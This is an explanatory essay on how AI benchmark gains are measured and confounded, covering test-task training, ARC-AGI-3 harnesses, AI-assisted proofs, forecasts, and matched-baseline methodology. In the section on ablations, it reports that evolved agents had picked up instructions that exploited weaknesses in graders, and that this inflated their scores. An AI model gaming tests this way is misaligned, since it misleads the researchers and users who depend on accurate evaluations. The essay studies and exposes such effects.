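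Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, proposed a way to correct for it: give every model the same practice before the test. They studied 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and fitted the formula

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and c_e is the compute at which models start to beat it. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ measures the newer models' advantage at equal compute. This advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, or on about 600,000 math problems, and the advantage shrank to half a percentage point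 on both tests.

They also ran the experiment in reverse. Fine-tuning only the older models raised their scores by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, gains similar to the lead that newer models had started with. Leaked answers probably don't explain this pattern, and a further experiment makes that explanation even less likely. Two other benchmarks are usually scored by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, and the newer models had no advantage on them in that format. When the researchers rewrote the same questions with lettered options, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. A memorized answer should have helped in either format, so the newer models had apparently just become better at multiple-choice tests.

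Scores still rose steadily with pretraining compute after the fine-tuning, so the tests could still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones despite the extra training. By one measure, the adjustment reduced the apparent progress per unit of compute about sixfold. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar effects on MMLU-Pro, so the same adjustment might remove some of the efficiency gains that regressions on that benchmark have measured. Their study predates the best reasoning models, so its result may not hold for them.

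The method needs a suitable set of practice questions, which many benchmarks lack. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) uses reinforcement learning at test time instead. GSM8K and another math benchmark, MathQA, ranked the same models quite differently before this training and much more similarly afterwards. The researchers also used held-out questions to check that the models had not simply adapted to the test items. Both methods require permission to train the model, which outsiders do not have for most leading systems. For those systems, the best available check is a test the developer could not have prepared for.

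### What ARC-AGI-3 asks and how it is scored

Each puzzle in ARC Prize's first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, shows a few pairs of colored grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The official test puzzles are secret and all different, but they resemble the public ones. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions with a program, and train on the reasoning behind the correct ones. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize says it believes something like this has happened, intentionally or not. As evidence, it describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 received the grids as numbers, in a prompt that did not mention ARC-AGI. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colors ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. The model must have seen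 ARC data in training, but the test does not show how much that data raised its score.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is harder to prepare for. It consists of games, each shown as a 64×64 grid of colored cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but is not told the rules or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. ARC Prize published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 secret. The secret games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones.

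Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them could finish. For each level, it ranked the people who completed it by number of moves and took roughly the middle one as the human baseline. If the baseline is h moves and an AI needs a moves, the AI's score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An AI that takes twice as many moves as the baseline to finish a level scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for finishing a level in unusually few moves. Only moves in the game count, so thinking longer between them doesn't lower the score.

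An AI that finished every level with 26% more moves than the baseline would score 63%, so a score of 63% doesn't mean that the AI solved 63% of the games. Most people would not reach 100% either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### From 0.51% to 99.9%

The best model scored 0.51% on ARC-AGI-3's secret games in March 2026. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had raised the best score to 7.78% by July. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays by the two models, which had scored below 0.5%. In one common failure, a model correctly saw what a move did but drew the wrong conclusion from it about how the whole game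 worked. Models also abandoned correct ideas or held on to wrong ones.

OpenAI found that some of the confusion came from the harness. ARC Prize's official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and short notes but not the plans behind them. The software also dropped the oldest messages when the history grew past 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and long histories were summarized instead of cut off. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens because it no longer had to work out the game again before each move.

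Other researchers got much more out of the same model. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, tested it in OpenAI's coding harness and in one they built themselves. With OpenAI's results, this gives four scores on the public games for one set of parameters:

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the 25 public games |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and summarized history | 38.3% |
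| Codex, with lasting notes and the ability to run code | 62.3% |
| Schema | 96.7% |

In Schema, the model writes a program that predicts what each move will do. The harness replays all the earlier moves through that program and reports every wrong prediction, and the model revises the program. The model can then use the program to search for a plan without making any moves in the game. When the model carries out the plan, the harness stops it at the first wrong prediction. On the ten hardest public games, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 72.9% with the full harness, 58.8% when it described the game in prose instead of code, and 52.4% when the harness didn't stop it at the first wrong prediction. In one game without the stop, it made 42 more moves after its first wrong prediction and ran out of energy.

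Zeng and colleagues conclude from these results that frontier models already had the ability to understand unfamiliar environments and lacked only the right harness. But the harness also supplied some of the ability. Search algorithms found many of the plans. People had also decided that the model should build a program and test it against the evidence, which is a large part of what the games are meant to measure. The public games are also easier, and anyone designing a harness can study them.

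Tests on unseen games can reveal whether a harness is too specialized. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game without a harness and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built around three other public games. On another game it scored 0% either way. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) examined why an agent designed for ARC-AGI-3 can outperform a general one that has the same information about the games. The two main adaptations were sorting observations by level and attempt, and controlling when the agent restarts a level. Neither would help with a task such as writing a contract. Retained reasoning is less specialized, because OpenAI already uses it in its ordinary products. It also makes the comparison with people fairer, since human testers could remember their plans between moves.

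ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on secret games in September with two harnesses. The model scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% in one that preserves its reasoning and condenses long histories. The poorer memory also raised the cost of the test from about $19,000 to $26,000. Extra reasoning could make up for some of the lost memory. In the standard harness, the score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum, while in the other it was already above 98% at medium.

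These figures give a rough split of the gain between the new model and the better harness. In the plain harness, moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%, or 54.9 points, and the better harness then added 37.2. The split changes if the harness is counted first. OpenAI's 38.3% for the older model came from the easier public games, so it is probably an upper limit for the secret ones. If so, the harness added at most 30.5 points and the new model at least 61.6. In either order, the model accounts for about 60% of the gain or more. This calculation assumes that September's standard harness works much like the one OpenAI examined in July, and squared scoring means that a point does not represent the same improvement at every score. Even with these limitations, both clearly contributed to the gain, and the model contributed more.

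GPT-6 Astra also did on its own some of what a harness had done for earlier models. ARC Prize observed that it turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track what was happening. ARC Prize had predicted this kind of development in its paper, citing chain-of-thought reasoning, which began as a technique for prompting GPT-3 and was later built into OpenAI's o1.

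OpenAI could have trained GPT-6 on many games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3, and outsiders can't inspect its training data. If it did, the model should do worse on unfamiliar games of another type. DiG-bench, released in August 2026, consists of text games with hidden rules. Zeng and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on its 21 public games in a basic harness at maximum effort, and the model won 19. The benchmark's developers had reported a 71% win rate for the strongest model they tested. So at least part of the improvement carried over to a different format, although hidden-rule games are still a narrow category. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, added nine days later, at 2.8%. If practice on similar games were enough, the smaller model would probably have done better, unless the two ran in different harnesses.

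By December, the choice of harness could decide which model came first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in the harness that preserves its reasoning but 70.3% in the standard one, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. ARC Prize's results page lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, presumably in the harness that preserves reasoning, which would put it behind GPT-6.2 Astra there. Google's Gemini 4 Argon dropped from 97.5% to 49.8% in the standard harness. Scores with reasoning preserved are probably more useful for choosing a product, because customers get the model with its memory intact. The standard harness is better for comparing models under identical conditions, but the result then depends partly on how well each model performs without its earlier reasoning.

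### What a cap on compute can isolate

The ARC Prize contest looks like a natural experiment for the debate about compute and ideas. Entries run offline on limited hardware, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* puts the limit at $50 of compute for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents a puzzle. The winning score on the secret ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. Since the entrants could not buy more compute, better ideas probably explain some of the gain, but not necessarily all of it.

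But the cap applies only to running the entry, not to the compute that other companies used to train the models on which entrants build. The winners in 2025 used a model with 4 billion parameters, generated practice puzzles for it, and let it keep training during the test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a leading 2026 entry based on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, 44 times as many. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the model would need 352 gigabytes, but the entry's four graphics chips had 96 gigabytes in total. Frieder removed some of the model's subnetworks, stored most of the rest at three bits per parameter, and trained the compressed version to imitate the original. The entry scored 87.2% on the contest's public leaderboard.

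This engineering is a real contribution because the large model would not have fit under the cap without it, but its value depended on having a good model to compress. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model in the same family, scored 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in August, according to ARC Prize. That is well above the 2025 winning score, although the two results come from different secret puzzles and the model may have used more compute per puzzle. An entrant with no new ideas could probably have raised their score considerably by replacing last year's base model with this year's.

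Entries that don't use a pretrained base model give a cleaner measure of ideas. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. This beats the 2025 winner at a tiny fraction of the size, but is far below 91%. The gap suggests that base models supplied much of the gain, although an entrant who starts from scratch also gives up techniques that work only with a large model. Separating the effect of the method from that of the base model would require running the 2025 method on the 2026 base model, and the 2026 method on the 2025 one.

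Frieder attributes the entry's result to many complementary choices rather than a single component. This fits the incremental view, as does the rest of the contest. The results under the cap show that ARC-AGI-2 no longer requires large amounts of inference compute, but they can't show that progress would have continued if companies had stopped training larger and better base models.

### Problems without an answer key

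Open mathematical problems usefully complement benchmarks because nobody has an answer to leak. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, the same summer it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Using a list shows what share of problems were resolved, whereas a series of famous proofs could come from a huge number of attempts on problems that happened to suit AI. djbinder also found that counterexamples, which a computer might find by brute search, made up a fifth of the AI results, slightly less than their share of human ones.

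The best-known result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and Claude. The hypothesis concerns how evenly the primes are distributed. To explain it, Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, imagines that every whole number x has a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime. The hypothesis says that the actual number of primes up to n differs from the number this model predicts by no more than about √n, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof came with 17.4 million lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean, and the Lean community has verified it.

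Alpöge did an important share of the work, according to his account quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He had been combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the collaboration to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The argument derives from the mathematician Sergei Stepanov's proof of an analogue of the hypothesis. Stepanov's method relied on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function is zero at the same point, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in long chains of an operation called a theta lift. Claude proposed how long the chain should be, a suggestion Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

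On this account, the human chose the direction and the model did most of the work. The evidence can't show whether Claude would have found the direction alone, or whether a less expert partner would have been enough. Alpöge is also an Anthropic employee, and only he saw the collaboration firsthand. The proof also built on other recent work, since his timeline begins with an OpenAI announcement on October 6, less than six weeks before the general form of the hypothesis was proved. But even on a generous estimate of the human share, the model contributed a substantial part of a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for more than 150 years.

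The proof partly recombined existing work, adapting Stepanov's argument and joining it to ideas from other areas of number theory. As with the Transformer, other people had access to the same ideas but had not combined them.

The proof could count as a success for the kind of hybrid system Gary Marcus prefers, since the neural network worked with Lean, which is symbolic software with exact rules. However, Lean checks steps but does not suggest them, and by Alpöge's account the surprising suggestions came from the language model. This objection may not be complete, because a checker that catches every error can also guide the search for a proof.

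Critics and believers agree surprisingly often on where this success should carry over. In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize argued that reasoning models can automate a field if the base model knows enough about it and the field offers an exact test of correctness. Mathematics with a proof checker meets both conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He is more alarmed because he thinks developers can also test whether an AI has made a better AI.

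Even after a checker confirms a result, Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which may take years. There is no exact test for a good explanation, so their satisfaction would be a different kind of evidence about the models' ability.

### Forecasts that were too low

Hardly anyone expected the proof so soon. In July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the hypothesis to be resolved in the 2040s, and a week before the proof they still expected 2035. Some of those forecasts were probably out of date, because many users do not update them. When asked, Claude put the chance of success within 40 days at 0.05%.

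In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record on other questions) and members of the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

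When models beat forecasts on a benchmark, forecasters may have underestimated either general ability or how much developers would train for the test. Revenue forecasts help separate these explanations, because developers can't train on leaked answers to customers' tasks. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was $100 billion by July. Price and marketing also affect revenue, but the underestimate makes it less plausible that models had merely become better at tests.

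Todd's scoring measures how fast AI improved but not why, so it does not favor the strict view over the incremental one. It does weaken predictions that rely on the track record of forecasters who expected existing methods to stall. Company leaders have a better record, but their predictions covered 18 months, and a trend can last that long without reaching human level.

### Abilities the scores do not cover

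A player of ARC-AGI-3 learns within a single game and can then forget everything. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tests whether a system improves over a long series of tasks. It gave the model Kimi K3.1 Pro several ways to store what it learned. The best result was 35% of the effort savings possible from learning on a stream of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and 11% on ARC-AGI-3. The model also used less effort when later retested on tasks it had already seen, but it saved none on new tasks from either benchmark. It had remembered particular solutions without becoming a better learner. The experiment used only simple methods and few runs, so a better memory system might do more. Even so, high scores on ARC-AGI-3 aren't evidence that continual learning is solved.

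A single proof also does not show that an AI is reliable, because a mathematician can discard a thousand failed attempts and keep the one that Lean accepts. A company that lets an AI handle its accounts has to deal with the consequences of its failures. GPT-6 Astra's much lower score on AutomationBench shows that high efficiency in unfamiliar games does not guarantee reliable office work.

In April, ARC Prize wrote that paradigm-shifting innovation by machines was still far out of reach. Its organizers now say AI can work through open problems once someone has formalized them, and they think the Riemann proof and ARC-AGI-3 draw on the same skills: setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring. Faisal reports that their next test, ARC-AGI-4, is planned for early 2027 and that its tasks will require new ideas instead of the application of known ones. The organizers will therefore have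 to decide what counts as a new idea.

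## How to test whether a paper's gain comes from its new idea

A machine learning paper usually supports its new idea with a table in which the new method scores higher than a baseline. The difference may come from the idea, but it could also come from extra compute, better tuning, better data or luck. Researchers can rule these out one at a time, mostly by giving the baseline the same compute, tuning and data as the new method. When they have done this for published methods, many gains have shrunk or disappeared, but some have held up.

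### Match the compute

Suppose a new method scores 65% on a benchmark and its baseline scores 60%, but the new method used twice as much training compute. In log-odds, the gain is

$$\ln\frac{0.65}{0.35}-\ln\frac{0.60}{0.40}\approx 0.21$$

The regression by Mertens and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.79 log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute. Doubling compute is about 0.30 of a tenfold increase on a log scale, so the expected gain is 0.79 × 0.30, or about 0.24 log-odds. With doubled compute, the baseline would therefore reach about 65.6%, slightly more than the new method, so the paper has not shown any gain from its idea.

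The idea may still be useful. With the slope of 0.47 that Mertens and colleagues found for larger models, doubling the compute would raise the baseline only to about 63.3%, and the idea might account for the other 1.7 points. Readers can use this calculation to judge when to be suspicious, but the researchers still have to run the baseline with the extra compute.

*When to Repair a Graph ANN Index* (2026) shows how estimating a baseline's score instead of measuring it can make a new method look better than it is. The paper studies search indexes that get worse as entries are deleted and need occasional repair. Its first version reported a large benefit from a new way of timing repairs, at a budget of about one repair. The baseline's score for one repair was estimated by drawing a straight line between its results for no repairs and four repairs, which credited one repair with 25% of the possible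 improvement. When the baseline was run with one repair, it achieved 50.6%, and the new method's advantage disappeared.

A complete test also runs the new method with the original compute. The example then has four scores instead of two, and the conclusion depends on the two that were missing:

| Baseline with double compute | New method with original compute | What explains the 65% |
|---|---|---|
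| 65% | 60% | The extra compute |
| 60% | 65% | The idea |
| 60% | 60% | Both together: the idea makes the extra compute useful |
| 65% | 65% | Either one alone, with no further gain from combining them |

The baseline should also get the same inference compute as the new method. If the new method writes 20 answers and picks one, the baseline should get 20 attempts too. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-tested small reasoning models and found that lowering the limit on answer length reduced their scores, so the effect of a more generous limit can be mistaken for a better method. Ignoring inference compute can also hide a real improvement. Two of the re-tested models, called L1, had been trained to write shorter answers. Neither scored higher than the model it started from, but getting a similar score with fewer tokens would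 still be an improvement.

Researchers also have to decide which resources to measure. A method can use the same number of operations as its baseline and still need more memory or time. Running times are comparable only when measured on the same machine. *AutoTuneBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on speeding up the software that runs language models, describes a configuration that was 17% faster than the baseline on one machine but only 0.5% faster on another of the same hardware model.

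### Tune the baseline as hard as the new method

Before training a network, researchers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. They usually try many settings for their own method and few for the baseline, which can produce a gain by itself. Suppose two methods are identical, and their scores across settings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 100 settings will beat the best of 5 by about 2.7 points on average.

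Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, showed how much this had mattered in language modeling. They compared the LSTM, which dates from 1997, with two newer recurrent networks: the Recurrent Highway Network and a design called NAS, which an automated search had found. An automatic tuner chose the settings for all three, and each network had the same number of parameters. These are the perplexities on the Penn Treebank (lower is better):

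| Design | Best earlier result | With equal tuning and 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 62.4, with 54 million parameters | 59.7 |

All three designs improved, but the oldest, the LSTM, improved most and performed best. Melis and colleagues think the Recurrent Highway Network gained less because its inventors had already tuned it thoroughly. The LSTM also performed best on a second set of texts, and on a third it nearly tied with the Recurrent Highway Network.

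Metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together, had the same problem for longer. Many researchers had reported more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training method from 2006. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) re-tested 14 methods, giving each the same network, 50 rounds of automatic tuning and ten final runs. The methods from 2019 did about as well as those from 2006. The contrastive loss came first on one measure for bird photographs, but the best newer methods beat it by 3 to 4 points on photographs of cars and of products for sale.

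The contrastive loss's poor reputation seems to come partly from a 2016 implementation that used only N/2 pairs from a batch of N images, which is 16 of the 496 possible pairs for a batch of 32. Later researchers copied its low scores into their own tables instead of running the method themselves.

More recent claims about optimizers have followed the same pattern. Researchers had reported that new optimizers could train language models up to twice as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that many of these researchers had run AdamW with settings from the GPT-3 recipe. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate made AdamW about twice as fast.

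Wen and colleagues then tuned 11 optimizers, including AdamW, one setting at a time. They kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until no change helped. None of the alternatives was more than about 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The original claim closest to this result was a 1.4-times speedup for SOAP, whose developers were among the few who had tuned the baseline separately.

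Comparing two methods under identical settings can be unfair because the best settings may differ between them. The best weight decay, which controls how strongly training shrinks the parameters, was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so a shared value would put at least one at a disadvantage.

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications* (Narang, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) re-tested more than 40 changes to the Transformer in one codebase, keeping the settings almost entirely fixed and matching either parameters or operations where possible. Most of the changes did not help. To check whether the fixed settings were to blame, the paper tried 25 configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer. Its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the 2.182 that the ordinary Transformer had reached after the same amount of training.

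Narang and colleagues argue that a useful change should work without special tuning. That is a sensible standard for a developer who wants to add a new part to an existing system, but it favors the baseline, whose settings people have had years to improve. Tuning one design also can't show how the others would have done if tuned. Still, several changes helped without special tuning. SwiGLU, a new activation function, cut the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789, and RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization, cut it to 1.821. Both are now standard in open models such as Llama.

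### Match the data and the test

Patel and Han found that newer training text helped small models more than newer training recipes did. A paper that introduces both a method and a dataset therefore also has to test the method on the old data.

The reasoning re-test shows how training data can confuse a comparison. OpenThinker, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 30.5% on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, while the model it was built from scored 12.3%. Its developers had fine-tuned it on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The best reinforcement learning model from the same family scored 19.7% without such a teacher. Hochlehnert and colleagues take results like these as evidence that supervised fine-tuning is the more mature technique. OpenThinker is better, but the comparison doesn't show how much of its advantage comes from the training technique and how much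 from the teacher's data.

The order of the training data can also affect a comparison. Sophia's developers tuned the learning rate of their baseline optimizer, AdamW, as a fair comparison requires. But their software did not fully shuffle the training text, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than usual. With shuffled text, Wen and colleagues found no significant advantage for Sophia in models below 500 million parameters.

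If both methods build on a pretrained network, they should use the same one. A widely cited metric learning paper from 2017 used ResNet50, while its competitors had used GoogleNet. Before any training on the bird photographs, ResNet50 already scored 48.7% on them and GoogleNet 41.1%, so much of the reported gain probably came from the change of network.

The test conditions have to match too, including the software that runs the test. Researchers should also choose their settings on separate validation data. Musgrave and colleagues found that most metric learning papers used no validation set. Researchers often checked the test score throughout training and reported the best one, which favors methods that were checked more often, since each check is another chance to get a high score by luck.

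### Repeat the runs and report the spread

Training starts from random parameters, and a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same method gets a different score each time. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each on small mathematics tests and found a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points between runs. On a test with 30 problems, one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. They recommend running tests of this size at least ten times and reporting the mean and standard deviation.

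With ten runs, most reinforcement learning gains on one popular small model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, were not statistically significant. The developers of Open-RS had reported gains of 10% to 15% on some tests. In the re-test, its three versions scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME'24, while the original model scored 28.7%. Another model, DeepScaleR, did hold up. It scored 37.0%, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points, and the original model's standard deviation was 4.8. The standard error of the difference is

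$$\sqrt{\frac{6.6^2+4.8^2}{10}}\approx 2.6$$

so the gain of 8.3 points is more than three standard errors. That only rules out luck between runs, and DeepScaleR might still have suited those 30 problems. But it gained 8.0 points on the following year's competition as well. All the models were small and date from early 2025 or before, so the re-test says little about reinforcement learning at the leading laboratories.

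A newer re-test looked at agent evolution, in which an AI system proposes changes to an agent's prompts, stored skills or harness and keeps the changes that score higher. For *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), researchers carried out 1,030 runs with seven such methods. They separated two kinds of luck. A finished agent scores differently each time someone tests it, with standard deviation σ. Each run of a method also produces a different agent, and the true quality of these agents varies with standard deviation τ. To detect a true difference of Δ between two methods, each method needs about

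$$N = 2\left(\frac{2.8}{\Delta}\right)^2(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$$

runs. The 2.8 comes from allowing a 5% risk of a false alarm and requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. In the 171 published results that Zeng, Lan and colleagues collected, the new method's median lead over its strongest competitor was 3.4 points. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the combined standard deviation was typically about 4.1 points, so detecting that lead takes 23 runs per method. Only six of the 171 results averaged more than one run, and none gave a variance. A table with one run per method would pick the best of four methods on Terminal-Bench 33% of the time, not much better than a random guess at 25%.

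Testing many ideas creates a further problem. If 19 changes have no effect, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-0.95^{19}\approx 62\%$$

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 newer versions of the Transformer with a 1.2-billion-parameter baseline, using the same data and settings and almost the same number of operations. Six versions seemed to help on a set of 12 benchmarks. After a correction for the number of tests, only Softpick (a gain of 0.9 points) and HybridNorm (0.7 points) still did.

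Even this correction depends on knowing how much the baseline varies. Zhao and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 0.21 points from only three runs, so the true value could plausibly be half as large or several times larger. HybridNorm had only one run at this size. The evidence for Softpick is better because all three of its runs beat all three baseline runs.

### Remove one component at a time

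Ablations, which remove parts of a method, help show which part produced the gain. Adding one component alone to the baseline also helps.

Zeng, Lan and colleagues did the reverse for agent evolution. They searched the instructions that evolved agents had accumulated for the one that seemed most responsible for the gain, and added it to the original agent. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark, this single sentence reproduced a median of 90% of the reported gain. It typically helped the agent exploit a weakness in the test, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. When the researchers repaired the tests with such weaknesses, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. More runs would not have exposed the problem, because the earlier gains were far too large to be luck.

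Ablations can also show that a familiar component matters more than the new one. When Melis and colleagues stopped their best LSTM from using the same word representations for input and output, its perplexity rose from 58.3 to 63.2. Without variational dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, it rose to 64.5. Both increases are larger than the 3.9-point gap between the tuned LSTM and the tuned Recurrent Highway Network. A researcher who added these known techniques along with a new design could easily credit the design with their effect.

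Removing a component can change the best settings for what remains, so researchers may need to retune the reduced version. Components also interact, as the ablations in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* showed, so researchers should test them in groups as well.

### Compare several sizes

A gain measured at one model size may grow or shrink at another. Wen and colleagues found that the best optimizers were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for small models but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the model trained with Muon, one of the leading alternatives, averaged 66.98% on ten benchmarks, compared with 67.15% for the AdamW model. They predicted from the trend in their results that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

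A later study reached a more favorable result. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspected that the new optimizers had looked worse at larger sizes because researchers had not adjusted their settings properly. In a wider network, each unit adds up more inputs, so the same learning rate can change its output too much. The right adjustment differs between optimizers. For Muon, the learning rate of a layer should grow as

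$$\eta \propto \sqrt{\frac{d_{\text{out}}}{d_{\text{in}}}}$$

where d_in and d_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs. Qiu and colleagues derived rules of this kind for several optimizers and reduced weight decay in proportion to width. Muon, SOAP and a third optimizer, Shampoo, then stayed about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Without the adjustments, the advantage vanished quickly as the models grew.

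Small tuning errors matter this much because loss falls slowly with compute. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, lowering loss by 2% takes about 50% more compute (0.98^(−20) ≈ 1.5). Qiu and colleagues estimate 40%, using a linear approximation.

Both studies found that these optimizers are better than AdamW at small sizes and that the often-claimed twofold speedup is too high, but their results differ for larger models. Wen and colleagues predicted the best settings at 1.2 billion parameters from smaller models and checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW, so their Muon runs may have been less well tuned. They also trained on up to eight times the Chinchilla amount of data, while Qiu and colleagues used compute-optimal amounts. I find the case for a lasting gain somewhat stronger, but neither study tested models above 1.4 billion parameters. Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters,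 was trained with a version of Muon, which shows that the method works at large scale but not how much compute it saves.

The best optimizer also depends on conditions other than model size. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) ranked two optimizers above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results largely to that study's much smaller batches.

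Zhao and colleagues repeated part of their experiment at 3 billion parameters. HybridNorm, which had passed at 1.2 billion, failed to train in all three attempts. The seven other promising versions all beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The best of them had been within the noise at the smaller size, while Softpick dropped from first to sixth. These results are more encouraging than the paper's title, but they ran the baseline only once at this size. If that run scored low by chance, all seven gains are too large.

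### Objections to matched tests

Matched tests are usually small, so they can miss ideas that help only at large scale. Comparing slopes can reveal some of these ideas. The Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM, for example, was visible in models with fewer than 30 million parameters. But a slope from a few small runs doesn't reliably predict the results of much larger ones. Suppose a method's compute-equivalent gain is 1.2 at one size and 1.4 with ten times the compute. If the trend continues, the gain will be about 2.2 after another thousandfold increase in compute. If each measurement could be off by 10%, the prediction ranges from about 1.1 to 4.5.

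A small test can also be unfair to a method designed for large models. Zhao and colleagues found that HyperConnections, which adds extra paths between layers, hurt performance at 1.2 billion parameters and failed to train at 3 billion. But its developers reported benefits in much larger models, and the version Zhao and colleagues tested left out part of the original design. Their result is mainly evidence against using that version in small models.

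Cost is a more practical objection. Each of Zhao and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter runs took eight AI chips about 16 hours. The team works at Tencent, one of the largest technology companies in China, and still left out eight further runs because of the cost. Most university groups have far fewer resources. Melis and colleagues' tuner needed about 1,500 trials for one model, which is affordable only for tiny models.

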